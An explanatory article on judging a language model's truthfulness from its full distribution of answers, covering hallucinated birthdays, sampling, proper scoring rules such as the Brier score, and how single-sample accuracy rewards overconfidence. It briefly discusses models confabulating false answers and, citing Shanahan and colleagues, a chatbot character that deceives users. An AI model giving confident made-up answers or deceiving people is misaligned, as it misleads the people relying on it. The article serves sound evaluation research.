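# Judging a language model's truthfulness by its distribution of answers instead of single samples

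## What is being judged when one question gets many answers?

A large language model is a program that computes probabilities for the next piece of a text. To write an answer, the software around the model draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because each draw is random, the same model can give different answers to the same factual question. Anyone measuring a model's truthfulness therefore has to decide whether to grade one answer or the whole range of answers the model might have given, each with its probability.

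In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report that in May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

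Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Hallucinated answers do not always vary so widely. When the same team asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered either 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word has one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the same research, reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different false titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

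### How a model arrives at an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates how a model chooses the next token, using a toy vocabulary of four words and the opening "So long and thanks for". The network gives each candidate a score, with 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Sampling means picking one of the four words at random with those probabilities. The model adds the chosen word to the text and computes new probabilities for the next word.

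Answers to questions come about in the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely first token, and once "Charles" is in place, "Darwin" is a likely second one. The probability of a complete response *y* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

p(y) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

If an answer starts with "Charles" with probability 0.9, and "Darwin" follows with probability 0.95, then the answer opens with "Charles Darwin" with probability 0.855. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw.

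Greedy decoding removes the random draw by always taking the most probable next token, which in the toy example is "all". In theory this yields one fixed response per question, but that response may not be the model's most probable answer. Jurafsky and Martin point out that each greedy choice is only locally the best one. Suppose a model puts probability 0.4 on "03" as the first token of a birthday, then spreads that probability almost evenly over the twelve months, and puts 0.3 on "15", which it always completes as 15-06. Greedy decoding starts with 03 and ends on a date that sampling would produce about 3% of the time. It never produces 15-06, which is roughly nine times as likely.

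Greedy decoding is not fully repeatable in practice either. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to how servers handle many users at once. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result. That order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which a user can't control. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a tiny rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of reasoning and change a model's measured accuracy. Some services no longer let users ask for greedy decoding through the temperature setting. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies, lists temperature, for example, among the settings that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores. Variation between answers is therefore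 normal for most people who use or test a model.

### The answer distribution

The probabilities p(y) belong to strings of text, and many strings give the same answer. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three responses and one answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, handle this with a function that maps every response to a class of responses with the same meaning. In their experiments a second language model does the mapping, by extracting a short standard answer from each response. The probability of an answer *a* is then the sum over all its wordings:

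q(a) = sum of p(y) over every response y that means a

The answer distribution is the full set of these probabilities for one question. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) had earlier added up the likelihoods of equivalent wordings this way. Adding them up can change which answer is most probable. If a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.30, "It's Paris" with 0.25, "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.10 and "Lyon" with 0.35, the most probable string is "Lyon", but the most probable answer is Paris, at 0.65. Nakkiran and colleagues call the probability of the top answer the semantic confidence. Evaluators can't list every possible response, so they estimate semantic confidence as the top answer's share of the samples they draw.

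Grouping answers by meaning can introduce errors. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how an automatic classifier can fail to match two responses that mean the same thing. This splits one answer into several groups and makes the model look more uncertain than it is. The problem was worst on short answers to trivia questions, where similar spelling doesn't reliably indicate the same meaning. An evaluator also has to decide how much detail counts. "Sometime in autumn" is a true reply to the question about Kalai's birthday, but it can't be grouped with any single date.

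An answer distribution describes a model under particular conditions, including the temperature, the wording of the question and any hidden instructions the company places before the user's text. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before answering. For these models, q(a) is the total probability of all the lines of reasoning that end in the answer *a*.

### Four things an evaluator can grade

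In a hypothetical register of 100 people, each person comes from town A, B or C. A model receives the question "Which town does this person come from?" once for each name. It has learned nothing that distinguishes one person from another, so its answer distribution is the same every time: A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. The true answers happen to have the same proportions, with 50 people from A, 30 from B and 20 from C. Each person still has only one home town. The model's 0.5 is how often it answers A about any given person, even though it equals the share of people who come from A.

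The set-up follows *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026), which considers a class of problems that a model cannot yet tell apart. In the paper, the usual method gives the right answer to 70% of them, and the other 30% contain a subtle condition that changes the answer. An evaluator facing the register could grade any of the following.

| What the evaluator grades | What that is for one person in the register | What the evaluator needs |
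|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | A, B or C, depending on the draw | One response |
| The most common answer | Always A | Several responses, grouped by meaning |
| The whole answer distribution | 0.5 on A, 0.3 on B, 0.2 on C | Many responses, or the model's own probabilities |
| The distribution together with the choice to abstain | The same three probabilities, and whether the model answers at all or replies "I don't know" | All of the above, and a decision about what abstaining is worth |

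The choice makes a large practical difference. Fan tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, and sampled 16 responses to each problem at the same temperature. A single sampled answer was right 51.5% of the time. The most common of the 16 answers was right on 68.0% of the problems, and at least one of the 16 was right on 83.6%. On 15.6% of the problems, therefore, the model produced the right answer at least once, but a vote among its samples did not select it.

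Most published scores use one response per question. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) lists LiveBench, WildBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard as benchmarks that use greedy decoding, and TrustLLM, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval as ones that use sampling. With sampling, the average over many questions estimates single-sample accuracy (also called pass@1), the probability that one sampled answer is correct. This number already describes the answer distribution, since for each question it equals the probability the model gives the true answer. Kalai and colleagues define a model's error rate in a similar way, as the probability that a sampled output is false. Neither number depends on how the model divides probability among wrong answers, so a model that puts 99% on one wrong birthday scores the same as a model that spreads 99% over hundreds of wrong birthdays.

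OpenAI sorts responses to questions with a single right answer into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, and considers errors worse than abstentions. In the birthday case, the question included the words "if you know", so a model with no good information should have abstained instead of giving a date.

### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

People often mix several qualities together when they call a model truthful. Accuracy is agreement between an answer and the world. Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies. If a calibrated model gives its top answer a 70% probability on each of a large set of questions, that answer is right on 70% of them. Observing this takes many questions, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or uncalibrated. The model in the register example is perfectly calibrated and often wrong. A model can also be accurate without being calibrated,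 as when its top answer is right on every question in a set but has only a 60% probability on each.

Honesty depends on whether what a speaker asserts matches what the speaker believes. An honest person can be mistaken, and a liar who has the facts wrong can tell the truth by accident. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish calibration from alignment, which they define as a model's behaviour following human goals or preferences. A model can behave just as its developers intended and still be overconfident in wrong answers.

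Honesty is the hardest of the three to judge from a model's output, because it is unclear what a model takes to be true, or whether it can take anything to be true. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) list three reasons why a person might state a falsehood: a sincere mistake, a deliberate deception, or a habit of making things up. They argue that only the last applies literally to a chatbot built on a base model, a model trained only to predict text. In their view, such a system has no beliefs or intentions of its own, though it can play a character that has them.

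They nevertheless propose telling the three cases apart by how the model behaves when it generates the response again. Their example is a model whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. Asked for the current champions, it will name France, the 2018 winners, and should do so nearly every time, much like a person with outdated information. An invented answer should change from sample to sample. A deceptive character might also repeat its answer, but that answer should change when people who know different things ask the same question.

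By this test the three birthdays look made up. If any one date had held 90% of the probability, three independent samples would all have differed from one another less than 3% of the time. The first sample alone could not have shown this, because a model with a wrong date firmly stored could reply 03-07, and so could a model choosing almost at random among the days of the year. A single false sample proves that the model can produce that error, but not how probable the error is, let alone what the model "believes".

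Repeated sampling also has limits as evidence of knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined questions that Llama and Gemma models answered falsely despite having the correct information, and found that the models gave a significant share of those false answers with high certainty. A stable wrong answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the right one. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) tested whether a narrow spread of answers indicates knowledge, using 200 samples per question. The spread helped predict correctness, but larger models often produced many different correct solutions to programming tasks, so the researchers concluded that spread is not a robust sign of what a model knows. This objection is weaker for a question about a birthday, which has only one correct answer.

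### Two positions on where truthfulness lies

One position is that truthfulness is a property of the distribution. Hu and colleagues ask "what distribution does the model produce, and what distribution should it match?" Fan treats the answer distribution as a forecast of the correct answer, much as a meteorologist gives a chance of rain. On this view, the model's distribution in the register example matches exactly what its information supports. If the model moved all its probability to A, it would overstate the evidence, and the 50 people from B and C would never get a correct answer. To do better, it would have to learn something that distinguishes the people from one another. The position also has a developed mathematical basis in scoring rules, functions that grade a whole probability distribution once the true answer is known.

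On the other view, truthfulness belongs to each statement a reader receives. Someone who asks about a person from town C will usually get a false answer, and it doesn't help that reader that the model's probabilities match the register well as a whole. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots that play a role, noting that a user who has sent real money to a real bank account will find little comfort in learning that the deception was only an act. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares false outputs to a student's guesses on a multiple-choice test, which makes them sound fairly innocent. One reader of the post objected by asking how useful a person would be if he made up an answer whenever he did not know one.

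The comparison with a test suggests that the two positions differ over what the person reading the answer knows. An examiner expects some guessing and can allow for it when marking, but a person who asks a chatbot one question sees only "B", with no sign that the model would have given a different town 70% of the time.

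## Why does accuracy on one sampled answer reward overconfidence?

Weather forecasters faced the problem of grading probabilities long before language models. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that a forecaster who knows how his forecasts will be scored may resort to "hedging" or "playing the system". He observed that it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything except what they believed.

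His solution was to ask for a probability for every possible outcome, and to charge the forecaster for the squared distance between those probabilities and what happened. Write q(a) for the forecast probability of outcome *a*, and a* for the outcome that occurs. A perfect forecast puts 1 on a* and 0 on everything else, so the loss is

Brier loss = (1 − q(a*))² + sum of q(a)² over every other outcome a

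A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance and dry weather 30% has a loss of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if it rains and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it stays dry. The loss is 0 for a perfect forecast and 2 for complete certainty about something that doesn't happen.

Multiplying out the first square gives 1 − 2q(a*) + q(a*)², and the last piece joins the other squares. Subtracting the whole loss from 1 then gives a score for which higher is better:

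Brier score = 2q(a*) − sum of q(a)² over all outcomes a

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that some work treats higher scores as better, but most recent statistical work treats scores as penalties, where lower is better. Readers who compare papers need to check which convention each one uses.

### Strictly proper scoring rules

The Brier score is one example of a scoring rule. Whether such a rule encourages honesty depends on its expected value. Suppose outcomes follow a distribution b and someone reports q. If S(q, a) is the score when outcome *a* occurs, the expected score is

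S(q, b) = sum of b(a) × S(q, a) over all outcomes a

The rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than b itself, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, and the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the condition, in 1956.

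Good's paper is also the source of the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, ln q(a*). It equals 0 for a perfect forecast and falls without limit as q(a*) approaches zero, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper and in everyday use. Among the public forecasting sites that Waghmare and Ziegel mention, Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

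A result that Leonard Savage published in 1971, building on McCarthy, explains what the two rules have in common. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who reports the true distribution b has an expected score equal to the sum of b(a)², which is 1 when one outcome is certain and lowest when all are equally likely. With two outcomes, rain or no rain, plotting this expected score against the probability of rain gives a curve that bends upwards everywhere. The straight line that touches the curve at the reported probability gives the expected score of that report, which is the line's height at the true probability. The curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so the expected score is highest when the reported probability is the true one.

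For example, if the true chance of rain is 70%, a report of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while the tangent for a report of 100% has a height of 0.4 at 70%. Savage's result also works in reverse. Any strictly convex function, as such curves are generally called, generates a strictly proper rule, and under a mild technical condition there are no other strictly proper rules. Gneiting and Raftery made this rigorous and extended it from finite lists of outcomes to general probability spaces.

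The same curve, turned upside down, measures uncertainty. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) lists the standard pairings of the logarithmic score with Shannon entropy, the usual measure in information theory, and of the Brier score with Gini impurity. Gini impurity is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which equals the chance that two independent draws from the distribution differ.

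### Scoring the register of towns

In the hypothetical register of 100 people, 50 come from town A, 30 from B and 20 from C. The model cannot tell the people apart, so it has the same answer distribution for every name. If we read that distribution as a forecast, as Fan does, scoring rules apply to it directly.

The distribution that matches the register puts 0.5 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.2 on C. A sampled answer is right with probability 0.5 for people from A, 0.3 for people from B and 0.2 for people from C, so single-sample accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38. The squared probabilities in the Brier score also add up to 0.38, so a person from A scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.38 = 0.62, a person from B scores 0.22 and a person from C scores 0.02. The average Brier score over the register is also 0.38, because both measures equal the sum of b(a)² whenever the answer distribution matches the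 truth.

Now suppose the model always answers A. Its accuracy is 0.50, because half the people come from A. Its Brier score is 1 for those 50 people and −1 for the other 50, which averages to 0. The table adds two more distributions. The last column gives the accuracy when an evaluator draws many samples and keeps only the most common answer.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Single-sample accuracy | Collision probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Accuracy of most common answer |
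|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.03 | 0.50 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.32 | −1.12 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | minus infinity | 0.50 |

None of these distributions contains information about where a particular person lives beyond, at most, the overall proportions. Yet ranking the models by single-sample accuracy puts the one that always answers A first, 12 points ahead of the one whose probabilities match the register. The model that always answers A is overconfident because it gives 100% probability to an answer that is right half the time. The Brier score ranks it last, behind even the model that picks a town uniformly at random.

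### Why accuracy favours the extreme

Expected single-sample accuracy is the sum of b(a) × q(a) over all answers a. Because this sum is linear in q, each percentage point of probability moved from B to A raises it by the same amount, 0.01 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.002, however much probability A already has. The distribution with the highest expected accuracy therefore puts all its probability on A.

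The Brier score penalizes the same move more heavily the larger it is. Starting from the matching distribution, shifting x of probability from B to A lowers the expected score by 2x². A shift of one percentage point lowers it by 0.0002, and a shift of ten points lowers it by 0.02, a hundred times as much. The penalty grows this way because the squared terms in the formula grow faster than the linear term as probability concentrates on one answer.

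Statisticians call this kind of accuracy the linear score, because the reward is the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery show that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". In their example, a forecaster who believes that a quantity follows a bell curve can raise her expected linear score by reporting a narrow flat block around the centre instead. They cite a 1969 paper by Winkler for the more general point that the linear score "encourages overprediction at the modes" (the most probable values).

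Grading only the most common answer, by contrast, gives overconfidence no advantage, but it cannot detect overconfidence either. Gneiting and Raftery call this the zero-one score, and it is proper but not strictly proper. In the register, every distribution with A on top earns 0.50, whether A barely leads B or is completely certain. The column also shows that a model can get 50% of the towns right without an overconfident distribution. Fan makes this point about majority voting, where the matching distribution gives the same top answer as the extreme one but still produces B and C some of the time.

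Scoring a model does not by itself change its distribution of answers. Accuracy is an improper scoring rule, which matters when developers choose between models by their scores or adjust a model to raise its score.

### Fan's identity

Fan's paper states exactly how much of a model's accuracy comes from concentration alone. The derivation takes three lines. It starts from the Brier score, adds the sum of squares to both sides, and divides by two:

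Brier score = 2q(a*) − sum of q(a)²

2q(a*) = Brier score + sum of q(a)²

q(a*) = ½ × Brier score + ½ × sum of q(a)²

The left side of the last line is single-sample accuracy. The sum on the right has a simple meaning too. Two independent samples both give the answer *a* with probability q(a) × q(a), so adding this up over all answers gives the probability that the two samples agree. This is the collision probability, and the identity becomes

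single-sample accuracy = ½ × Brier score + ½ × collision probability

Accuracy splits into a Brier score part and a collision part for each question as well as on average. For a person from C and the matching distribution, accuracy is 0.20, with 0.01 from the Brier score and 0.19 from collisions. For the whole register and the distribution 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, accuracy is 0.43, with 0.16 from the Brier score and 0.27 from collisions.

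The true answer a* does not appear in the collision probability. If everyone in A moved to C, the model's samples would agree with one another as often as before. In the register, going from the matching distribution to complete certainty raises the collision half from 0.19 to 0.50 and lowers the Brier half from 0.19 to 0, so the entire gain in accuracy comes from the half that does not depend on where people live.

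The identity also explains why accuracy ignores how a model divides probability among wrong birthdays. Suppose two models each put 1% on the true date. The first puts the other 99% on a single wrong date, and the second spreads it evenly over 330 wrong dates. Both have an accuracy of 0.01. For the first model, this is the sum of a Brier half of about −0.480 and a collision half of about 0.490. For the second, the halves are about 0.008 and 0.002. The Brier half heavily penalizes the first model's confident error, but the collision half cancels that penalty with a nearly equal bonus for consistency.

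This bonus grows fastest when the most common answer becomes more likely, because half the collision probability rises with q(a) at a rate of q(a). In one of Fan's examples, the correct answer has a probability of 0.15 and the most frequent wrong answer has 0.50. A small increase in the wrong answer's probability then adds more than three times as much to the bonus as an equal increase in the correct answer's. Fan calls this bonus the sharpening term, because "sharpening" usually means making a distribution more concentrated.

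### Why it has to be the square

Any quantity can be subtracted from accuracy and added back, so the identity is interesting only if the collision probability is special. Fan requires that the subtracted quantity, X(q), not depend on which answer is true, and that the remainder, q(a*) − X(q), be strictly proper. Half the collision probability is the only quantity that meets both conditions, up to an added constant.

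The proof uses a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, with correct answers in proportions b. The expected remainder is the sum of b(a) × q(a) over all answers *a*, minus X(q). Because probabilities add up to 1, q can change only by moving probability between answers. At the best distribution, no small move can increase the expected remainder, so adding a little probability to any answer must change it by the same amount. Per unit of probability added to answer *a*, that change is b(a) minus the rate at which X rises with q(a). Strict propriety requires the best distribution to be q = b for every b. The rate must therefore equal q(a), up to an amount that is the same for all answers, and the quantity that rises at the rate q(a) is ½q(a)².

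Fan checks this against a case with true proportions of 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25, as in a register of eight people with five from A, one from B and two from C. Subtracting half the sum of squares makes the best distribution exactly 0.625, 0.125, 0.25. Subtracting only a quarter of the sum removes too little of the bonus for concentration, and the best distribution becomes 0.875, 0, 0.125. Subtracting the full sum removes too much and gives about 0.48, 0.23, 0.29, which is flatter than the truth. Subtracting a third of the sum of cubes also fails, giving about 0.69 on A, nothing on B and 0.31 on C. That model would never give a correct answer for the person from B, who makes up an eighth of the register.

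### When the model gets several tries

Many evaluations, especially of mathematics and programming, count a question as solved if at least one of k samples is correct. For a single question, this measure, pass@k, equals 1 − (1 − q(a*))^k. It seems to correct the way single-sample accuracy rewards overconfidence, since a model that always gives the same answer gains nothing from extra samples.

Pass@k has its own bias. Fan proves that any smoothly increasing function of q(a*) splits into a strictly proper score plus a term that does not depend on the true answer, and that the split is unique up to a constant. For k = 2, the extra term is the sum of q(a)² minus two thirds of the sum of q(a)³. For general k, it rises with q(a) at a rate of k × q(a) × (1 − q(a))^(k−1), which increases until q(a) reaches 1/k and then decreases. Among answers with probabilities below 1/k, the extra term therefore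 favours the more common ones, as it does in plain accuracy. Among answers above 1/k, it favours the less common ones, which flattens the distribution.

The table shows the result for the register of eight people. Each row gives the distribution with the highest expected score.

| What the evaluator scores | Best probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | 1, 0, 0 |
| Pass@2 | 0.71, 0, 0.29 |
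| Pass@4 | 0.51, 0.16, 0.33 |
| Pass@16 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 |
| Brier score | 0.625, 0.125, 0.25 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.625, 0.125, 0.25 |

With two tries, the highest-scoring distribution still leaves out town B. With four it is already flatter than the true distribution, and with sixteen it is close to even, because A would appear at least once in almost any batch of samples and putting more probability on the rarer towns raises the score more. Replacing accuracy with pass@16 therefore rewards underconfidence instead of overconfidence.

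The logarithmic score also depends only on q(a*), but its extra term is constant, so it doesn't favour any distribution over another. With three or more possible answers, it is the only score based on q(a*) alone that has this property, apart from changes of scale and added constants. Bernardo proved a version of this in 1979 and argued that when judging a scientist's conclusions, only the probability close to the true value should count. Gneiting and Raftery consider that open to debate. The Brier score is strictly proper because it also includes the squared probabilities of the wrong answers. With only two possible answers, a score based on q(a*) alone also accounts for the wrong answer, whose probability is 1 − q(a*).

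An evaluator can also estimate the Brier score without bias from a handful of samples. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* to grade models whose probabilities they cannot compute. Fan shows that no finite number of samples gives an unbiased estimate of the logarithmic score.

Neither rule gives credit for being close when the possible answers have an order, so a birthday one day off counts the same as one six months off. For quantities such as temperature, meteorologists often use a different proper rule, the continuous ranked probability score. It adds up Brier losses over every possible threshold ("below 10 degrees", "below 11 degrees" and so on), so a near miss gets a smaller penalty than a distant one.

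### Irreducible uncertainty and calibration error

A low Brier score can mean that a model's probabilities are wrong or that the questions are hard for it. The expected loss separates neatly into these two parts. For a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, averaging the loss over the true proportions b gives

expected Brier loss = 1 − 2 × sum of b(a) × q(a) + sum of q(a)²

Adding and subtracting the sum of b(a)² turns this into

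expected Brier loss = [1 − sum of b(a)²] + sum of (q(a) − b(a))²

The expression in brackets is the Gini impurity of the correct answers. It does not depend on q, so redistributing probability cannot reduce it. The remaining sum is the calibration error, which is zero only if q equals b. In the register of 100 people, the irreducible part is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. A model that matches the register has no calibration error and loses 0.62 per question on average. A model that always answers A adds a calibration error of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, for a total loss of 1. The logarithmic score splits in the same way, into the Shannon entropy of the correct answers and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from b.

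In a small example with real forecasts from Brier's original paper, rain fell on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart would do best to give rain a 30% chance every time, for a loss of 0.42. If he used 20% from the historical record instead, his loss would be 0.44, and the difference of 0.02 is the calibration error (0.1² for rain plus 0.1² for dry weather). Predicting dry weather with certainty every time would be right on seven of the ten occasions but give a loss of 0.60. Brier wrote that anyone who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself", and he expected forecasters to learn this quickly.

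The forecaster in the example had a loss of only 0.19, well below 0.42, the lowest possible for a constant forecast. He did better because he could partly tell wet occasions from dry ones. The uncertainty is therefore "irreducible" only for someone who cannot distinguish the cases any better. A person's home town is not a matter of chance, and a model that learned something about the people in the register could lower its loss further.

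Suppose surnames divide the 100 people into two groups of 50. The first has 40 people from A, 5 from B and 5 from C, and the second has 10 from A, 25 from B and 15 from C. A model that matches its probabilities to the proportions in each group loses 0.34 per person in the first and 0.62 in the second, an average of 0.48. That is 0.14 less than the model that treats everyone alike, even though neither model has any calibration error.

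Forecasters call this improvement resolution, and write the average loss as uncertainty minus resolution plus a calibration term called reliability. Here the average loss is 0.62 − 0.14 + 0 = 0.48. According to *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), the meteorologist Allan Murphy's version of this split is exact when forecasts take a limited set of values, but not when they vary continuously. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the three-part split from the Brier score to every strictly proper score.

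Calibration alone is a weak achievement because a model can be perfectly calibrated with no resolution, by ignoring the surnames and giving everyone the same three probabilities. The uncertainty term makes scores from different benchmarks hard to compare. Gneiting and Raftery warn that when forecasters face different sets of situations, a better score may only mean that the outcomes were easier to predict. A Brier score of 0.38 is the best possible for a model that cannot distinguish the people in the register, but it would be poor on a quiz about national capitals.

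### The case of a single question

The argument against accuracy depends on the model facing several questions that it cannot tell apart. For one question with one known answer, b puts 1 on that answer and 0 on all the others. If the person comes from C, accuracy, the Brier score and the logarithmic score are all highest when the model puts all its probability on C. Fan states this limit explicitly. The conflict in the register arises because the model has to use the same three probabilities for all 100 people, so raising the probability of A for the people who live there also raises it for the 50 who don't.

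Scores that share a best distribution can still rank models differently, even on a single question, because real models rarely reach that distribution. Suppose one model puts 0.40 on the true answer and 0.60 on a single wrong one, while another puts 0.35 on the true answer and 0.05 on each of thirteen wrong ones. The first model scores higher on accuracy and the logarithmic score, but the second scores higher on the Brier score, at about 0.55 against 0.28, because its errors are spread over many answers. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice between rules depends on the application. An evaluator who considers a false answer more harmful when the model repeats it consistently has a reason to prefer the Brier score.

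Real questions are also seldom as hard to tell apart as the names in the register. Each name is a different piece of text, and a large model could in principle memorise a separate answer for each. If it did, raising accuracy would mean learning the facts. The proof covers groups of questions for which the model has a single distribution of answers. Actual models will meet that condition only roughly, and better for obscure facts than for famous ones.

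A model probably knows little about the birthdays of little-known people beyond how common each date is. Suppose that is all it knows about a large group of them, and that the most common date belongs to 0.4% of the group. If its answers follow the true frequencies, its single-sample accuracy is about 0.3%, and its Brier score (where higher is better) is about 0.003. If it gives everyone the most common date with complete certainty, its accuracy rises to 0.4%, but its Brier score falls to −0.992.

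## How can a distribution be scored when only samples are seen?

The Brier score depends on the probability of every possible answer, which evaluators rarely know. Companies that sell access to proprietary models return the generated text and sometimes token probabilities, but even then the information is partial. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) requested the five most probable candidates for each token, but GPT-5.4 returned only one.

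An evaluator could not calculate the distribution of answers even from complete token probabilities, because nobody can list every wording and line of reasoning that leads to a given answer. But the evaluator can ask the same question repeatedly and compare the answers.

### Scoring a pair of answers

Two independent samples are enough to estimate the Brier score, 2q(a*) − sum of q(a)². Each sample is right with probability q(a*), so awarding one point per correct sample gives 2q(a*) on average. The samples agree with a probability equal to the sum of q(a)², so deducting a point whenever they agree removes the right amount on average. Shao and colleagues combine the two steps:

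estimate = (1 if the first is right) + (1 if the second is right) − (1 if they agree)

| The two samples | Points for correct answers | Deduction for agreeing | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One right, one wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong in different ways | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same wrong answer twice | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A pair with one right answer and one wrong answer can score as much as a pair with two right answers, because the scores only have to be correct on average over all the pairs a model could produce. Suppose a model gives the right answer half the time and one particular wrong answer the other half. Three quarters of its pairs contain a right answer and score 1, while a quarter repeat the error and score −1. The average is 0.5, which is the model's Brier score. If the model spread the wrong half over many different answers, it would almost never repeat an error,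 and the average would rise to about 0.75.

The same check works for the hypothetical register of 100 people, where the model answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For a person from C, 36% of answer pairs contain at least one right answer, 34% repeat the same wrong answer and 30% contain two different wrong answers. The average mark is 0.36 − 0.34 = 0.02, which matches the formula.

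### Five answers, and why observed frequencies mislead

Suppose a model gives the answers A, A, B, A and C to one question, and A is true. Five samples make ten pairs. Nine of them contain at least one A and score 1, and the pair of B and C scores 0, so the average is 0.9.

A more obvious method treats the observed frequencies as the model's probabilities. This puts 0.6 on A and 0.2 each on B and C, which gives a score of 2 × 0.6 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.76.

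Both methods use 0.6 as the share of correct answers, so the gap comes entirely from their estimates of the collision probability. Three of the ten pairs agree, which gives an estimate of 0.3. Squaring the frequencies gives 0.44 because it amounts to drawing two of the five answers with replacement. One time in five, this compares an answer with itself, which always counts as agreement, so the method overestimates how often the model repeats itself.

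Fan avoids this by estimating the probability of a sampled answer from its share among the *other* samples. For the Brier score, this leave-one-out method gives each sample two points if it is right, then subtracts the share of the other samples that match it. Each A scores 2 − 2/4 = 1.5, B and C score 0, and the average over the five is again 0.9.

For larger batches, counting is easiest. If answer *a* appears n(a) times among N samples, the estimated collision probability is the sum of n(a) × (n(a) − 1) over all answers, divided by N × (N − 1). Gates (2026) points out in *Finite-Resolution Information from Collision Statistics* that collision probability is also known as Simpson concentration, a standard measure of diversity. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026) applies the formula to language models and reports its reciprocal as an effective number of different outputs.

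The pairwise estimate is unbiased, so its average over all possible batches equals the true score. The score from observed frequencies is too low by (1 − collision probability) / N on average. This error is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and largest for a model with highly varied answers, so it favours overconfidence.

With two samples per question, this error can reverse a ranking. In the register example, the matching distribution has a Brier score of 0.38 and ranks above the overconfident distribution 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, which has 0.32. When they are scored from the frequencies in two samples, the matching distribution averages 0.07 and the overconfident one 0.09, so the overconfident one ranks higher. Asking about more people would not correct this, because the same error affects every question.

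An unbiased estimate for a single question can still be misleading. If four sampled answers are correct and one is wrong, the estimate is exactly 1, the score of a perfect model, whatever the wrong answer is. An evaluator should therefore average the estimates over many questions, or draw many samples per question, before drawing strong conclusions.

### Which scores allow an unbiased estimate?

A general rule comes from research on peer prediction, which studies how to reward people for honest reports when nobody can check the truth. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) proves that *k* samples allow an unbiased estimate of a quantity exactly when it is a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the probabilities.

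The chance of seeing a particular sequence of *k* answers is a product of *k* probabilities. An estimator assigns a number to each sequence, so its average is a weighted sum of these products, which is a polynomial of degree at most *k*. Accuracy has degree one and needs one sample, the Brier score has degree two and needs two, and pass@k needs *k*.

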